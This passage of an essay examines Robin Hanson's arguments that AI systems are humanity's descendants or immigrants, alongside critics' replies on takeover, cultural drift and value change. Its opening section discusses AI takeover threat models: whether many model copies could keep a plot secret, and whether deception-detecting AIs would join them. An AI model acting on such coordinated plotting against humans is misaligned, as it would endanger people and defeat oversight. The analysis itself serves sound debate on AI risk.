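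He concludes from this that writers shouldn't treat many copies of a model as a single character. He says the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra does this in a story about AI takeover, where "Alex" is sometimes one copy and sometimes all of them. He also concludes that violent plots would be hard for AI systems, as they are for people, because every new recruit might give the plot away. He adds that an AI system trained to catch deception in other systems would have no particular reason to join them, because it needn't think of itself as being on the machines' side.

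If each recruit to a plot has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, and each decides independently, a plot with 100 recruits has about a 37 per cent chance of staying secret, and one with 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. But copies of the same model may not decide independently. If a hundred copies read the same message and all react in the same way, the plot has about a 99 per cent chance of staying secret, as though there were only one recruit. If copies do react alike, a dishonest model is much more dangerous than a dishonest employee, but an honest model is more reliable, since all hundred copies would report the plot.

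Clever people also have strong ties to less clever people, such as a parent, spouse or friend. Barnett's comparison would be closer if gifted people had no such ties, came in groups of a million identical twins, and could read one another's messages faster than anyone else could follow. They might still quarrel among themselves, but we couldn't infer that from how the clever people we know behave.

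Hanson's reply to the fear of machine propaganda relies on rivalry between AI systems. He says that teams of advertisers and game designers have been outwitting individuals for decades, and that our protection, if we have any, comes from listening to many competing persuaders and trusting other teams to advise us. That could keep working if the advisers are as good as the persuaders and don't share an interest in misleading us. It would fail if one company's model did most of the persuading and advising.

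Critics have answered the point about coalitions by citing the history of empire. European states had fought each other for centuries, yet their diplomats met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. Hanson answers this sort of argument by saying that AI systems will start out inside our society, each serving particular people. One critic replied with an imaginary island, Atlantis, which forbids its people to learn European science but hires Europeans as servants, craftsmen and managers. After three centuries the Europeans greatly outnumber the islanders and run almost everything. The critic thought it absurd to expect the islanders to still be safely in charge merely because the newcomers had arrived gradually and on the islanders' terms.

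Even if Barnett is entirely right about divided loyalties, that would not by itself make people safe. When Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521, most of his soldiers were Tlaxcalans and other local peoples who hated the Aztecs. Although the war did not divide Europeans from Indigenous Americans, it ended with Europeans ruling Mexico, and the Tlaxcalans eventually lost most of the privileges they had won by choosing the stronger side.

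### AI systems as immigrants

By 2026, people who welcomed AI and people who feared it were both calling it an immigrant. El HuffPost's *Noah Harari hiela Davos con su reflexión más provocadora* reports that in January Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, used the phrase "AI immigrants" for robots that would do work people no longer want, such as factory jobs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used it that same month to warn political and business leaders in Davos about AI.

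In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari described millions of AI systems that would arrive at the speed of light and without visas. He granted that they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers. He then listed the usual complaints that human immigrants take jobs, change the culture and may be politically disloyal. He said he wasn't sure these were true of all human immigrants, but that they would "definitely be true of the AI immigrants".

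Hanson thinks that people wrongly treat AI systems as they once wrongly treated foreigners, while Harari thinks that accusations which are often unfair to foreigners are fair to AI systems. Harari's view is consistent, because the same accusation can be false of one group and true of another. But his argument requires each accusation to be both true of AI and a good reason for alarm.

Wages are the easiest to compare. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans came to Miami within a few months and enlarged the city's labour force by about 7 per cent. The economist David Card found almost no effect on local wages, though George Borjas later argued that wages fell substantially for men who hadn't finished high school. Immigrants also create work by spending money on rent, restaurants and haircuts. AI systems would spend mainly on chips and electricity, which would support far fewer local service jobs, and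 running a copy of a program costs less than any immigrant needs to live on. Harari has good reason to expect AI to affect jobs more than immigration does, but "definitely" is too strong while nobody knows how many new jobs AI will create.

AI populations could also grow much larger and faster than immigrant populations. The United Nations estimates that about 304 million people, fewer than one in twenty-five, live outside the country where they were born. Hanson notes in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* that the Amish and Haredi Jews, whose populations grow unusually fast, have long doubled every two decades. At that rate, a community grows about a millionfold in 400 years, or twenty doublings. A program whose copies doubled every month would grow that much in twenty months. Shortages of chips and power would probably slow it down, but a host country would still have far less time to adjust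 than any country has had with human newcomers.

Harari's complaint about culture is weaker. He expects AI systems to change art, religion and romance in every country, and asks how parents who dislike a child's immigrant boyfriend would feel about an AI one. Change alone is a poor reason for alarm, as Hanson would say, and Harari doesn't explain why this change would be worse than those that followed printing or television. But the parents might have a reason to object that doesn't apply to any immigrant. Harari said in the same talk that there is no evidence that AI systems feel anything. A mother could welcome a son-in-law from any country and still not want her daughter to spend her life with something that can't love her back.

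His point about loyalty concerns the owners of AI systems. He expects these systems to serve a company or government abroad, most probably in China or the United States, and he remarked that the American government urges other countries to shut out human immigrants while letting American AI in. Most immigrants don't serve a foreign company or government. They may feel attached to two countries, but nobody can change all their opinions overnight with a software update. A country that worries about this kind of control is worried about foreign power, and it would worry in the same way about a foreign company that owned all its newspapers.

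The difference grows if AI systems gain political rights. Harari ended by asking leaders whether they would recognise AI systems as legal persons. Immigrants who become citizens get one vote each, and it takes about eighteen years to raise another voter. If every copy of a program had a vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election by running more copies the night before. We could refuse AI systems the vote because they are so easy to copy, rather than because of what they are made of, and still respect them in many other ways.

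Immigrants' children usually move closer to the host country in their attitudes. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture: Persistence and Evolution*, followed the attitudes of immigrants' descendants in the United States over several generations. Attitudes to cooperation, children's independence and income redistribution moved towards the American norm fairly quickly. Deep religious beliefs, political orientation and some family and moral values moved much more slowly. Studies of only the second generation had made values look more persistent than they are. How attitudes changed also depended on the country the ancestors came from.

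AI systems don't go to school with the neighbours' children, so we can't count on this process. They do start with an advantage, because developers train them on far more human writing than any immigrant has read. Developers can also retrain a system that behaves badly. But an immigrant's daughter absorbs local values partly because she wants friends, a job and perhaps a husband. An AI system may learn what the locals value without having any such reason to value it too. Human generations also follow one another slowly enough for each to influence the next, while a company can replace a model with a very different one within months.

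Hanson himself told a reader who compared AI systems with colonists that these systems aren't now living on another continent, and won't exist until we make and teach them. He meant this as reassurance, but it also weakens the charge of prejudice. A country that turns away a refugee leaves an existing person worse off. People who want to delay building powerful AI may be giving up great benefits, but they aren't turning away anyone who already exists.

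Finally, immigrants can seldom overpower their hosts. They usually arrive poor, unarmed and in a minority, and individually they are about as capable as the people they join. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), an edited conversation from October, Harari argued that AI will be different because a less intelligent being has never controlled a more intelligent one. That claim is too sweeping, since boards of directors dismiss brilliant scientists and babies get their parents out of bed at night. But his example was chickens and humans, and exceptions are much harder to find across a gap that wide.

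In Davos he told the traditional story of a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it for themselves. Historians doubt much of this story, but Hawaii is a well-documented case that fits Hanson's own proposed reliance on trade, law and property much better. Foreign merchants, missionaries and planters settled there in the nineteenth century, mostly in peace. The kingdom had courts and a written constitution, and from 1850 it allowed foreigners to buy land. In 1887 an armed group made up largely of settlers and their sons forced the king to accept a new constitution, which took away most of his power and many of his subjects' right to vote. Six years later a similar group overthrew his sister, Queen Liliʻuokalani, while American marines stood by in Honolulu.

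In 1845, many Hawaiians signed petitions against selling land to foreigners or appointing them to high office. Foreigners owned the warships, which was reason enough to sign even for someone who didn't think they were worse people than Hawaiians. Some of the traders and missionaries the petitioners dealt with every day must still have found the petitions ungrateful or even bigoted.

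## 2023 to 2026: whether AI systems are our descendants

The Hawaiians who signed the petitions of 1845 had no reason to regard the planters as their children, but Hanson thinks we have reason to regard AI systems as ours. In his August 2023 essay for Quillette, he says his main point is that future AI systems of human ability are "literally our descendants". If he is right, people who fear AI have mistaken their own descendants for invaders.

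His argument has five steps:

1. "Genes", in Hanson's broad sense, can be in culture as well as in DNA, though for billions of years they were mostly DNA.
2. Most human "genes" are now in culture, which evolves much faster than DNA and has more influence on what people do.
3. Developers want AI systems to share our world, so they are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, markets and law.
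4. AI systems that help to build better ones will tend to pass these tendencies on. They therefore carry our genes and are our descendants.
5. Natural selection generally favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones. An instinct to fight AI systems because they are strange is therefore "a huge evolutionary mistake".

The second step is true of much that varies between people, but less clearly true of what they have in common. A baby born in Lagos and adopted in Oslo will speak Norwegian and probably pick up Norwegian views about religion, manners and family. But babies everywhere cry when they are hurt and cling to whoever looks after them, without being taught. An AI system can learn from our writing what Norwegians and Nigerians think, but it may not acquire what people never needed to write down.

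The last step describes what selection would favour, which may not be what people feel. Hanson himself had said that we never evolved a habit of favouring distant and peculiar offspring.

### Pebbles, viruses and novels

Some critics told Hanson that he was using "descendant" as a metaphor, because AI systems have no DNA and don't belong to our species. He answered in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that the word is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, and that evolution through DNA is only one case of such selection.

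Hanson counts anything that resembles its cause and can pass the resemblance on as a descendant, and he accepts some odd consequences. If you kick a pebble into other pebbles, they roll in roughly the same direction, and by this definition they are your descendants. They aren't worth much, because they share hardly any of your features and friction soon stops them. An avalanche and the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb go on for longer, but they also end quickly. A computer virus that copies itself is a better candidate, especially if it can alter its copies, because its line might then last. A novel resembles its author in some ways and may lead other people to write similar novels, so Hanson counts both those novels and their writers as descendants, though novels depend on people to reproduce far more than people depend on novels.

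Hanson's definition of descendants includes even pebbles, so he needs a way to rank them. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely in many possible futures. He expects advanced AI systems to rank unusually high, because they are already inheriting almost everything in our culture that they can. He thinks the coding of behaviour in DNA was never going to last.

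One reader replied that very few evolutionary biologists would accept such a stretched meaning. Hanson has the stronger argument about the theory, since Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about DNA. But if "descendant" can cover a kicked pebble, calling something a descendant doesn't settle how we should treat it. That depends on Hanson's ranking, and AI systems don't clearly rank highest. They inherit a lot of culture and may spread widely, but a system capable of running the economy would need our support less than any baby does. People who fear AI are asking whether such a system would harm our other descendants. If it would kill our grandchildren, it fails one of Hanson's conditions.

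### Earth people and space people

Hanson often compares the fear of AI with an imaginary campaign to stop anyone from leaving Earth. The campaigners argue that Earth is ahead for now but space is much bigger, so its settlers will eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks they are mistaken because no space people exist yet, and the first will be emigrants with the same languages, faiths and DNA as the people who stay behind. In his view, human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds, and AI systems are the descendants who will settle the rest.

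In a hypothetical example, 10 per cent of Earth's eight billion people love opera. If settlers in space grow to eighty billion and the same share of them love opera, the number of opera lovers rises from 0.8 billion to 8.8 billion and their share of all people stays at 10 per cent. An opera lover who wants her taste to spread then has no reason to keep people at home. If only 2 per cent of the settlers love opera, the overall share falls to 2.7 per cent, but the number still triples to 2.4 billion.

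Hanson allows that opposing emigration could make evolutionary sense if you expect your own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. But even then, you would have to weigh that loss against the growth of the whole economy.

The comparison also assumes that the settlers keep the same interests. In Lantz's paraphrase of their conversation, Hanson told Katja Grace that AI systems will continue our arguments, such as Plato against Aristotle, and will feel strongly about them. Grace pointed out that he also expects minds to change a great deal as they spread, perhaps so much that we would see nothing of value in them. The eighty billion settlers might then have no opera. Hanson replied that developers are making AI systems in our image. He added that any descendants, human or not, may forget what mattered to us, and that our ancestors took the same risk with us.

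A reader of another of Hanson's 2023 posts, *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, raised a different worry, that settlers cut off from Earth for a few thousand years might come back to conquer it or kill its people. If they did so in the first version of the example, eight billion opera lovers would still be alive in space, ten times as many as if nobody had left, and their share of the population would still be 10 per cent. By this measure the emigration would have been a great success. But people on Earth deciding whether to allow it would also need to know the risk of such an attack, which the measure leaves out.

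### Which loyalties spread one's traits

Hanson set out the theory behind the comparison in *Fertile Factions*, posted in May 2023. He uses "faction" to mean a group that people favour more than their selfish gains would justify. He calls a faction "fertile" if its members have more of your genes or memes than other people do. (Memes are pieces of culture that people copy from one another, such as tunes and beliefs.) Selection can directly favour a habit of supporting fertile factions, but not infertile ones.

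| Loyalty to | Fertile? | Hanson's reason |
|---|---|---|
| One's religion, nation, profession or hobby | Yes | Members share more of one's genes or memes than outsiders do |
| One's own generation | No | Later generations carry the same genes and memes |
| One's own gender | No | Reproduction needs both genders and keeps them in balance |
| Fellow introverts | No | The more introverts there are, the worse each one does |
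| People who live on Earth | Rarely | Settlers in space would come from Earth |
| Humans with ordinary biochemistry | Rarely | Mirror-image humans would be other humans' children |
| Biological minds | Rarely | AI systems could carry our memes and join our other factions |

Mirror-image humans would have bodies made of reversed versions of the usual molecules. Hanson thinks ordinary diseases couldn't harm them, though they would need special food. In the last three rows, as he does for space, he makes an exception for people who expect to be worse than average at passing on their traits to the newcomers.

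One reader disputed the row about generations, arguing that people who profit now at the expense of the world a century later may still spread their genes, because if the world becomes a wasteland, their descendants will be the ones living in it. Hanson could reply that such people are loyal to their own families, which helps spread their genes, and not to their whole generation.

Mirror life has since become the subject of a real dispute. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might live on simple nutrients found almost anywhere and escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They were afraid of an epidemic, though in Hanson's scheme they might look like a faction resisting expansion.

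Hanson thinks evolution gave people habits of supporting particular fertile factions, and that people generalised these into a habit of supporting anyone similar. He compares this with people wanting kinds of sex that can't produce children, although evolution favoured the kinds that can. He ends by asking whether readers who now understand this really want to promote infertile factions.

The comparison with sex undercuts his argument. Couples who use contraception know that it spreads no genes, and few of them see that as a reason to stop. The women who campaigned for the vote were supporting an infertile faction by his definition, but they were right. The fact that selection would not favour a loyalty is evidence about its history or its future, but it doesn't settle whether to give that loyalty up.

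### Why anyone should want what selection favours

Hanson gives his best reply to this objection in *Our Big Oops*, a later post about culture. He imagines a reader who doesn't mind being badly adapted as long as they achieve their other goals. Hanson answers that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through descendants in the distant future needs those descendants to exist.

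That is true, but it makes survival a means to something else. A bookshop owner who has to sell coffee to stay open would be foolish to refuse on principle. But if she could stay open only by getting rid of the books, she might as well close. Similarly, people who want their descendants to keep loving one another gain nothing if those descendants survive only by no longer doing so.

The reply also doesn't apply to people whose goals have nothing to do with lineage. A childless nurse, for example, can hope that nobody will kill her patients without misunderstanding evolution. Another reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* observed that people rarely give moral weight to descendants simply for being descendants. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity in general because humans share a certain kind of experience.

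### Two lines of inheritance

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, argues that Hanson's definition of "genes" conflates several lines of human inheritance that can be passed on separately. The blogger accepts that AI systems will probably inherit our memes, but says they would inherit nothing from our DNA unless someone made a considerable effort to preserve it. On this view, people who object to being replaced are defending one line of inheritance against another, which isn't an evolutionary mistake. The blogger adds that even the gut bacteria we excrete would count as descendants under Hanson's definition.

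People can also inherit memes without genes, as when an adopted daughter picks up her parents' jokes and table manners, or genes without memes, as when a sperm donor's son has the donor's chin but none of his habits. Most people who adopt love the child no less, so Hanson is right that parental love doesn't depend on DNA. But adoptive parents love a child they have brought up, and they would hardly feel the same about a stranger who had read all their letters.

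Hanson can accept that there are two lines of descent and still say, as he believes, that the cultural one matters more. Many people would also rather pass on their convictions than their eye colour. But this is a judgment about what is worth passing on, and we can't derive it from selection, which operates on both lines.

### Whose descendants they would be

So far the argument has treated humanity as a single parent. If we divide humanity into families, Hanson's exception for people who are worse than average at passing on their traits may cover nearly everyone.

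Suppose a thousand families each have an equal share of the world's distinctive traits, and AI systems come to hold almost all the places that people hold now. If ten families supply 90 per cent of what is distinctive in those systems, perhaps because they wrote most of the text or own the companies, the other 990 share the remaining 10 per cent. Each of the 990 falls from 0.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. So 99 per cent of families would have the evolutionary reason for opposing AI that Hanson expects only unusual people to have. They would still gain in absolute terms if the whole population grew more than tenfold.

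Ordinary descent is more like this than it seems. A child gets half its DNA from each parent, so an ancestor ten generations back contributes about a thousandth on average. Many family lines die out. In any distant human future, most people will be descended from strangers or so distantly related to us that it hardly matters. This is a good answer to someone who fears AI because it would end the family line in the year 4000, but it doesn't address a father's worry about the children he already has.

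Hanson also concedes that descendants can become rivals. In the Quillette essay he says it might make sense to take Earth's side once both Earth people and space people exist, and he objects only to taking it before then. But people can often do the most about a rivalry before it starts. For example, a king with only one province to leave to his heirs has more options before he has a second son than after both sons have raised armies.

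Real children can be dangerous rivals. In 1512 the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II gave up his throne under pressure from his son Selim, who had the army's support, and Bayezid died within weeks. Selim then had his brothers and several nephews killed. Every later sultan was descended from Selim, so Bayezid's genes were passed on through the son who had forced him from the throne.

Selection favours indulging descendants only up to a point. Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother is equally related to all her young, while each of them is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Selection therefore favours young that demand more than it favours her giving. A mother bird that feeds the loudest chick until the others starve may leave fewer grandchildren. If AI systems are our descendants, so are babies, and the theory doesn't imply that we should give the newest descendants whatever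 they want.

### Why Hanson came to fear human drift

From 2024 Hanson gave much of his attention to a danger in human culture. He describes how he came to it in an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He had noticed that in standard economic models, innovation slows to a stop when population falls. He looked into why people were having fewer children and found about half a dozen cultural trends. It puzzled him that so many trends had the same effect, and he concluded that cultural evolution, the process that had made humans so successful, was broken.

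On The Jim Rutt Show he explained that a creature may change by following a programme that selection favoured long ago, as many trees do when they drop their leaves in autumn. A population may also change because selection favours some variants over others. He calls any other change "drift", because nothing makes it likely to be useful. People who have lived through such a change may like it, but their liking it is weak evidence that it will help their culture last.

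In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares culture to a car on a winding road. The driver can stay on the road if it doesn't bend too sharply, she can see where it goes, and the wheels respond. For a culture, he considers how fast its circumstances change, how fast its norms drift, how many separate cultures there are, and how severely a culture suffers for its mistakes.

He thinks all of these were favourable three centuries ago. World population then took about a thousand years to double. Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities tried to live as their parents had, and when one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it after war, famine or disease. Circumstances now change much faster, and people admire activists who push for large changes. Governments have turned villagers into citizens of about two hundred nations. The elites of those nations now share nearly a single culture, and cultures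 hardly ever die out.

Variety among cultures makes it less likely that all of them will fail. If each of a hundred cultures has a 90 per cent chance of going badly wrong, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 38,000 if they develop independently, but 90 per cent if they all copy one another.

Hanson thinks technology and business keep improving because firms can try new methods and customers abandon the ones that fail. But he worries about norms that no one can change alone. His example in the interview is the ban on paying organ donors, which almost every country has but Iran does not. Other countries can learn from Iran's experiment only if Iran does well enough to persuade them.

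If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and shrink over the coming centuries. Fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim would come to dominate. They might then grow rich, merge into a new world culture and drift too.

His best evidence is that birth rates have fallen in countries as different as South Korea, Iran and Brazil. But in all three, fewer children now die, girls spend longer at school and more people live in cities. Similar economies could explain much of the pattern without a single elite culture. Some of his other examples, such as overspending on medicine and overregulation of business, depend on contested views about the right amount of spending and regulation.

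The On Memetics blogger also disputes the word "drift". In biology it means change without selection, but the blogger thinks selection acts strongly on memes. The blogger argues that people now get most of their memes from outside their families, so memes can spread even if they leave their hosts with fewer children. People spend time and money on learning and spreading ideas that they might have spent on babies. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) suggested that "maladaptive culture" might be a clearer name for the problem, without accepting the blogger's theory.

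The blogger's point also raises a difficulty for Hanson's account of descendants. If everyone a culture converts is its descendant, a culture with few births could still be very successful. Hanson might answer with the example of the Shakers, a celibate American sect that relied on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the 1840s, but only two or three remain. A culture that doesn't produce new people has to keep recruiting other people's children. AI systems could change that if they can carry a culture on, so anyone who believes they can should worry less about the birth rate.

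Hanson sees AI as a possible remedy for cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops* he suggests that the very low wages he predicts for AI workers would expose them to strong selection. But he says they would add to the selection of cultures only if they were free to develop cultures independently of ours, a condition many people would refuse. His fear of drift therefore gives him another reason to favor freeing digital minds.

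By his own measures, AI might also make the problem worse. Faster growth would change circumstances faster. And if a handful of companies supplied most of the world's AI systems, those systems could have fewer separate cultures than humans have now.

### Whether the fear of drift fits the charge of prejudice

In May 2023, in *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, Hanson calmly predicted that our descendants' values would drift "without obvious limits", and observed that some people "fiercely hate the prospect". His later remarks sound much like those of the people he had accused of resenting the future. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reports that a year later, in a talk at Manifest, a forecasting conference, he said that cultural drift scared him and that there would be "hell to pay". In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he feels "betrayed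 and adrift" because he has lost trust in a culture he loved.

On the most consistent reading, he objects to changes that make a culture worse at surviving, rather than to unfamiliar values in themselves. He says in the same passage that he can't stay loyal to his own culture's norms, so he isn't simply defending what he grew up with. He worries that the Amish and the Haredim might drift too once they had won, but doesn't object that a world they ran would seem strange to him.

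His earlier work supports this reading. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes an older post in which he called ours the most "unadaptive" era ever and imagined distant descendants shaking their heads at it. Lantz's paraphrase of the 2023 conversations has him most confident that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, and doubtful that change will outrun the ability to adapt. He still expects better-adapted people to win in the end, but he now thinks our civilisation may fall first. That is mainly a change in his predictions, and it doesn't require a change in his values.

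In late September 2026 Hanson urged readers of his blog not to "other" AI systems, and four days later he posted a warning that innovation without feedback is drift. He apparently sees no conflict between the two positions.

He applies the same standard to whatever might replace us. The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* introduces an interview in which he warns that the present world order will probably collapse and that a more adaptive successor will take its place. Other advocates of a successor want more from it than the ability to last. Rats and influenza are also adaptive, so although being adaptive helps a successor last, it can't be enough to make one worthy.

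On this reading Hanson doesn't contradict himself, but he has to give up part of the charge. In 2023 he said that people are more willing to control AI systems than human descendants because of partiality. He now believes that some changes in our descendants' values would be disastrous and that it may be worth a great effort to prevent them. Someone who fears AI can believe the same thing but disagree about which changes would be disastrous. Hanson may argue that his standard is better, but he can't treat the wish to prevent a change in descendants' values as a sign of prejudice in itself, because he has that wish too.

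He also has to give up some of the reassurance he took from history. In 2023 he argued that people would have voted against most past changes and would have been wrong to. On The Jim Rutt Show he says that the good results of past change shouldn't comfort us much, because change has never been so fast. He expects AI to make it many times faster, so people who fear AI can make the same argument.

The remedies are also awkward for him. In *Our Big Oops* he considers splitting the world into many isolated groups, or bringing back poverty, war and disease, and he admits these would do enormous harm. The alternative is to replace natural selection with another way of guiding culture. But in 2023 he called the central powers that could control the next generation's values "dangerous and distasteful". If someone has to guide culture, he needs to explain how they would differ from those central powers.

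His standard also leaves out most of what people hope for from the future. He defends adaptiveness by arguing that a lineage has to survive "so it can be there to do other things". Yudkowsky had asked him in 2008 what those other things were, and whether the future would contain them if hardly anyone in it cared about them.

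## 2023 to 2024: replies that separate ordinary value change from total value loss

Hanson had complained that people who trusted human descendants more than AI systems could hardly explain why. In spring 2023 he recorded a series of conversations about AI risk, and several of his guests offered explanations.

Hanson wanted to talk because the two sides kept failing to persuade each other. His *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* mentions a study that compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. The median expert put the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 at 3.9 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Hanson had heard a rumour that the two groups discussed four dangers at length, and that AI was the only one on which their views did not move closer.

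The fullest replies came from three of his guests. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, according to Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a blog about AI and thinks it very likely that AI will destroy everything of value. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he and Hanson had tried to describe possibilities outside Yudkowsky's scenario of doom. Lantz condensed all three conversations into his own words, so his account is a guide to their arguments but not their wording.

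### Customs and the values beneath them

Grace suggested that most changes in human values over history have been in instrumental values, which are things people want as a means to something else. She thought core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, had changed much less. For example, she enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to prefer another vegetable, but she would mind losing the wish to enjoy her meals.

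Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubted that anyone can tell which values are core. For example, he said, people want both to make profits and to be liked, but don't know which they want for the sake of the other. He argued that if Grace can't sort this out in her own case, she can hardly judge whether an AI system wants things for the right reasons.

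He made the same point about music. Someone may not mind if a song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as people still like music. They may not even mind if music disappears, if people enjoy something else that is complex and takes skill. It bothered Hanson that no principle determines where to stop. Grace replied that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value.

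Hanson has found a serious problem for anyone who wants to list core values and build them into a machine. But people can recognise clear cases without knowing where the boundary lies. They can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one without knowing how many hairs make a beard. Grace's clear case was a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows. She was fairly sure it would leave out whatever she cares about, even though she couldn't say exactly what that is.

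### How far human values have moved

Some evidence supports Grace. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where stealing openly from someone could win admiration because it showed the thief wasn't afraid.

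The study did not find all seven rules in every society, though anthropologists may not have asked about some of them. A bigger limitation is that the rules require people to help their group but don't specify who belongs to it. A slave raider who fights bravely and divides his captives fairly among his brothers follows several of the rules. A society could therefore adopt or abolish slavery without changing these results. The study also compares societies with one another and does not follow any of them over time.

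In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev compared World Values Survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved apart. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. The share of people who thought children should learn obedience, for example, fell in Australia and rose in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

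These findings support Hanson's claim that human values are plastic. Forty years is less than two generations, and people did not converge on a single outlook despite having more trade, travel and television than ever before. But the survey covers subjects on which people are known to differ, such as religion, work and family. It doesn't ask whether it would be bad if no one ever felt anything again.

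The two studies are compatible, because people in a country can change their views on divorce and obedience while still admiring courage and loyalty. Neither study shows how close any society has come to total value loss, but they suggest that someone can accept most of Hanson's history and still doubt that humans have ever moved far toward such a loss.

### Limits set by biology

Grace and Mowshowitz both thought that human bodies keep human values within bounds, and that machines have no such bounds. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, though not delighted, since those aren't his values. He felt the same about most past civilisations. Hanson asked whether this meant that most random futures should be good too, given that most random pasts were. Mowshowitz said no, because he thought those civilisations were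 tolerable for reasons specific to biological humans.

Hanson objected that people demand far more conformity from AI systems than from their own grandchildren. Mowshowitz agreed that he did, and thought it right to be partial. But he said he would also be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AI systems to. Mowshowitz agreed with Hanson's suggestion that he was using biology as a proxy for other things he cares about.

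That answer makes the disagreement about prediction rather than prejudice. A landlord who asks for payslips uses them to predict whether a tenant will pay the rent. They may be a poor guide, but he isn't prejudiced against people without payslips if he accepts other good evidence. By the same reasoning, Mowshowitz should relax about a machine if he has good evidence that it shares the values he cares about.

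In his synthesis, Hanson expects human values to change greatly "without being much limited by some unmodifiable 'human core'". He names mind-reading, social media and genetic engineering as new ways to change people even without advanced AI. Some people who fear AI agree, and expect drugs, brain implants and gene editing to make human nature adjustable, perhaps within a few decades of the arrival of AI far more capable than we are. If they are right, biology gives us reason to trust our near descendants, but much less reason to trust distant ones who have redesigned themselves.

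Hanson also told Aaronson that some version of laughter, anger, love, law and markets will probably last, because they aren't accidents but serve functions. This seems right for functions that remain useful. Octopuses and humans evolved similar eyes separately because both need to see. But most octopuses live alone, and they have no equivalent of weddings. Love helps creatures that raise helpless young and laughter helps creatures that need friends, so a system that reproduces by copying a file might not need love or laughter.

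### Whether people from the past would approve of us

Mowshowitz thought that an average person from ancient Greece or Egypt would be shocked by our world at first but would then see a lot of good in it, including longer lives, better houses and less disease. He thought this person would also, on reflection, endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery.

Hanson wanted to separate growth in our abilities from changes in our values. He then listed changes the visitor might hate. We no longer worship his gods, honour family lines or treat the old with respect. We talk back to authority, indulge ourselves, have more sexual partners and put romance above duty to our families. Many ancient people would also be troubled by how thoroughly we command and destroy nature.

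Mowshowitz replied that most of the old customs were ways to secure prosperity and order. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop once he learned there were none. Hanson answered that people didn't think of marriage, war or death in this way. A Greek mother who buried her son with the proper rites wasn't making a bargain with anyone. She might still give up the rites if she became convinced that they did nothing for him, but she would have corrected a factual belief and would love her son the same as before.

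The conversations with Mowshowitz and Aaronson both returned to how much people's values depend on reasons. Hanson thinks arguments do little and people mostly go along with the world around them. Aaronson mentioned a Rebecca Goldstein novel in which Plato visits the present and instantly accepts modern views about race and women. He found the speed implausible, but suggested that our world would seem ordinary to Plato after a decade. Hanson said that many people would attribute this to Plato being human, and would not expect the same of minds outside the human range.

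People can get used to a world without endorsing it on reflection, as prisoners get used to prison. We could tell the difference if we could send visitors both ways between ancient Athens and the present. If Plato came to reject slavery after ten years with us, and a modern visitor came to accept it after ten years in Athens, habit would explain both changes. If only Plato changed his mind, we would have some reason to think our view is better by standards he shared.

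Lantz asks whether you would rather have a time machine send you to a random moment in history or to a moment a hundred years later, and he expects people on average to prefer the later one. He suggests that moral improvement might be almost a law of nature, though he noticed that nobody in the conversations argued for this. Many people would choose the later date, but they might do so mainly for practical benefits such as better dentistry, rather than because they expect people to be more moral.

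### One per cent a generation

Aaronson thought the speed of change mattered most. He thought people could accept a 1 per cent change each generation, even if it eventually led to a very different future. An abrupt takeover would worry them far more, partly because they would have much less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

Suppose each generation loses 1 per cent of the inherited values it still holds, and a generation lasts 25 years. After *n* generations the share left is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 69 generations, or 1,700 years. If the same changes happen a hundred times faster, half the inherited values are gone in about 17 years.

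| Share of inherited values left | Generations' worth of change | At the ordinary pace | A hundred times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10.5 | 260 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 per cent | 69 | 1,700 years | 17 years |
| 10 per cent | 229 | 5,700 years | 57 years |
| 1 per cent | 458 | 11,500 years | 115 years |

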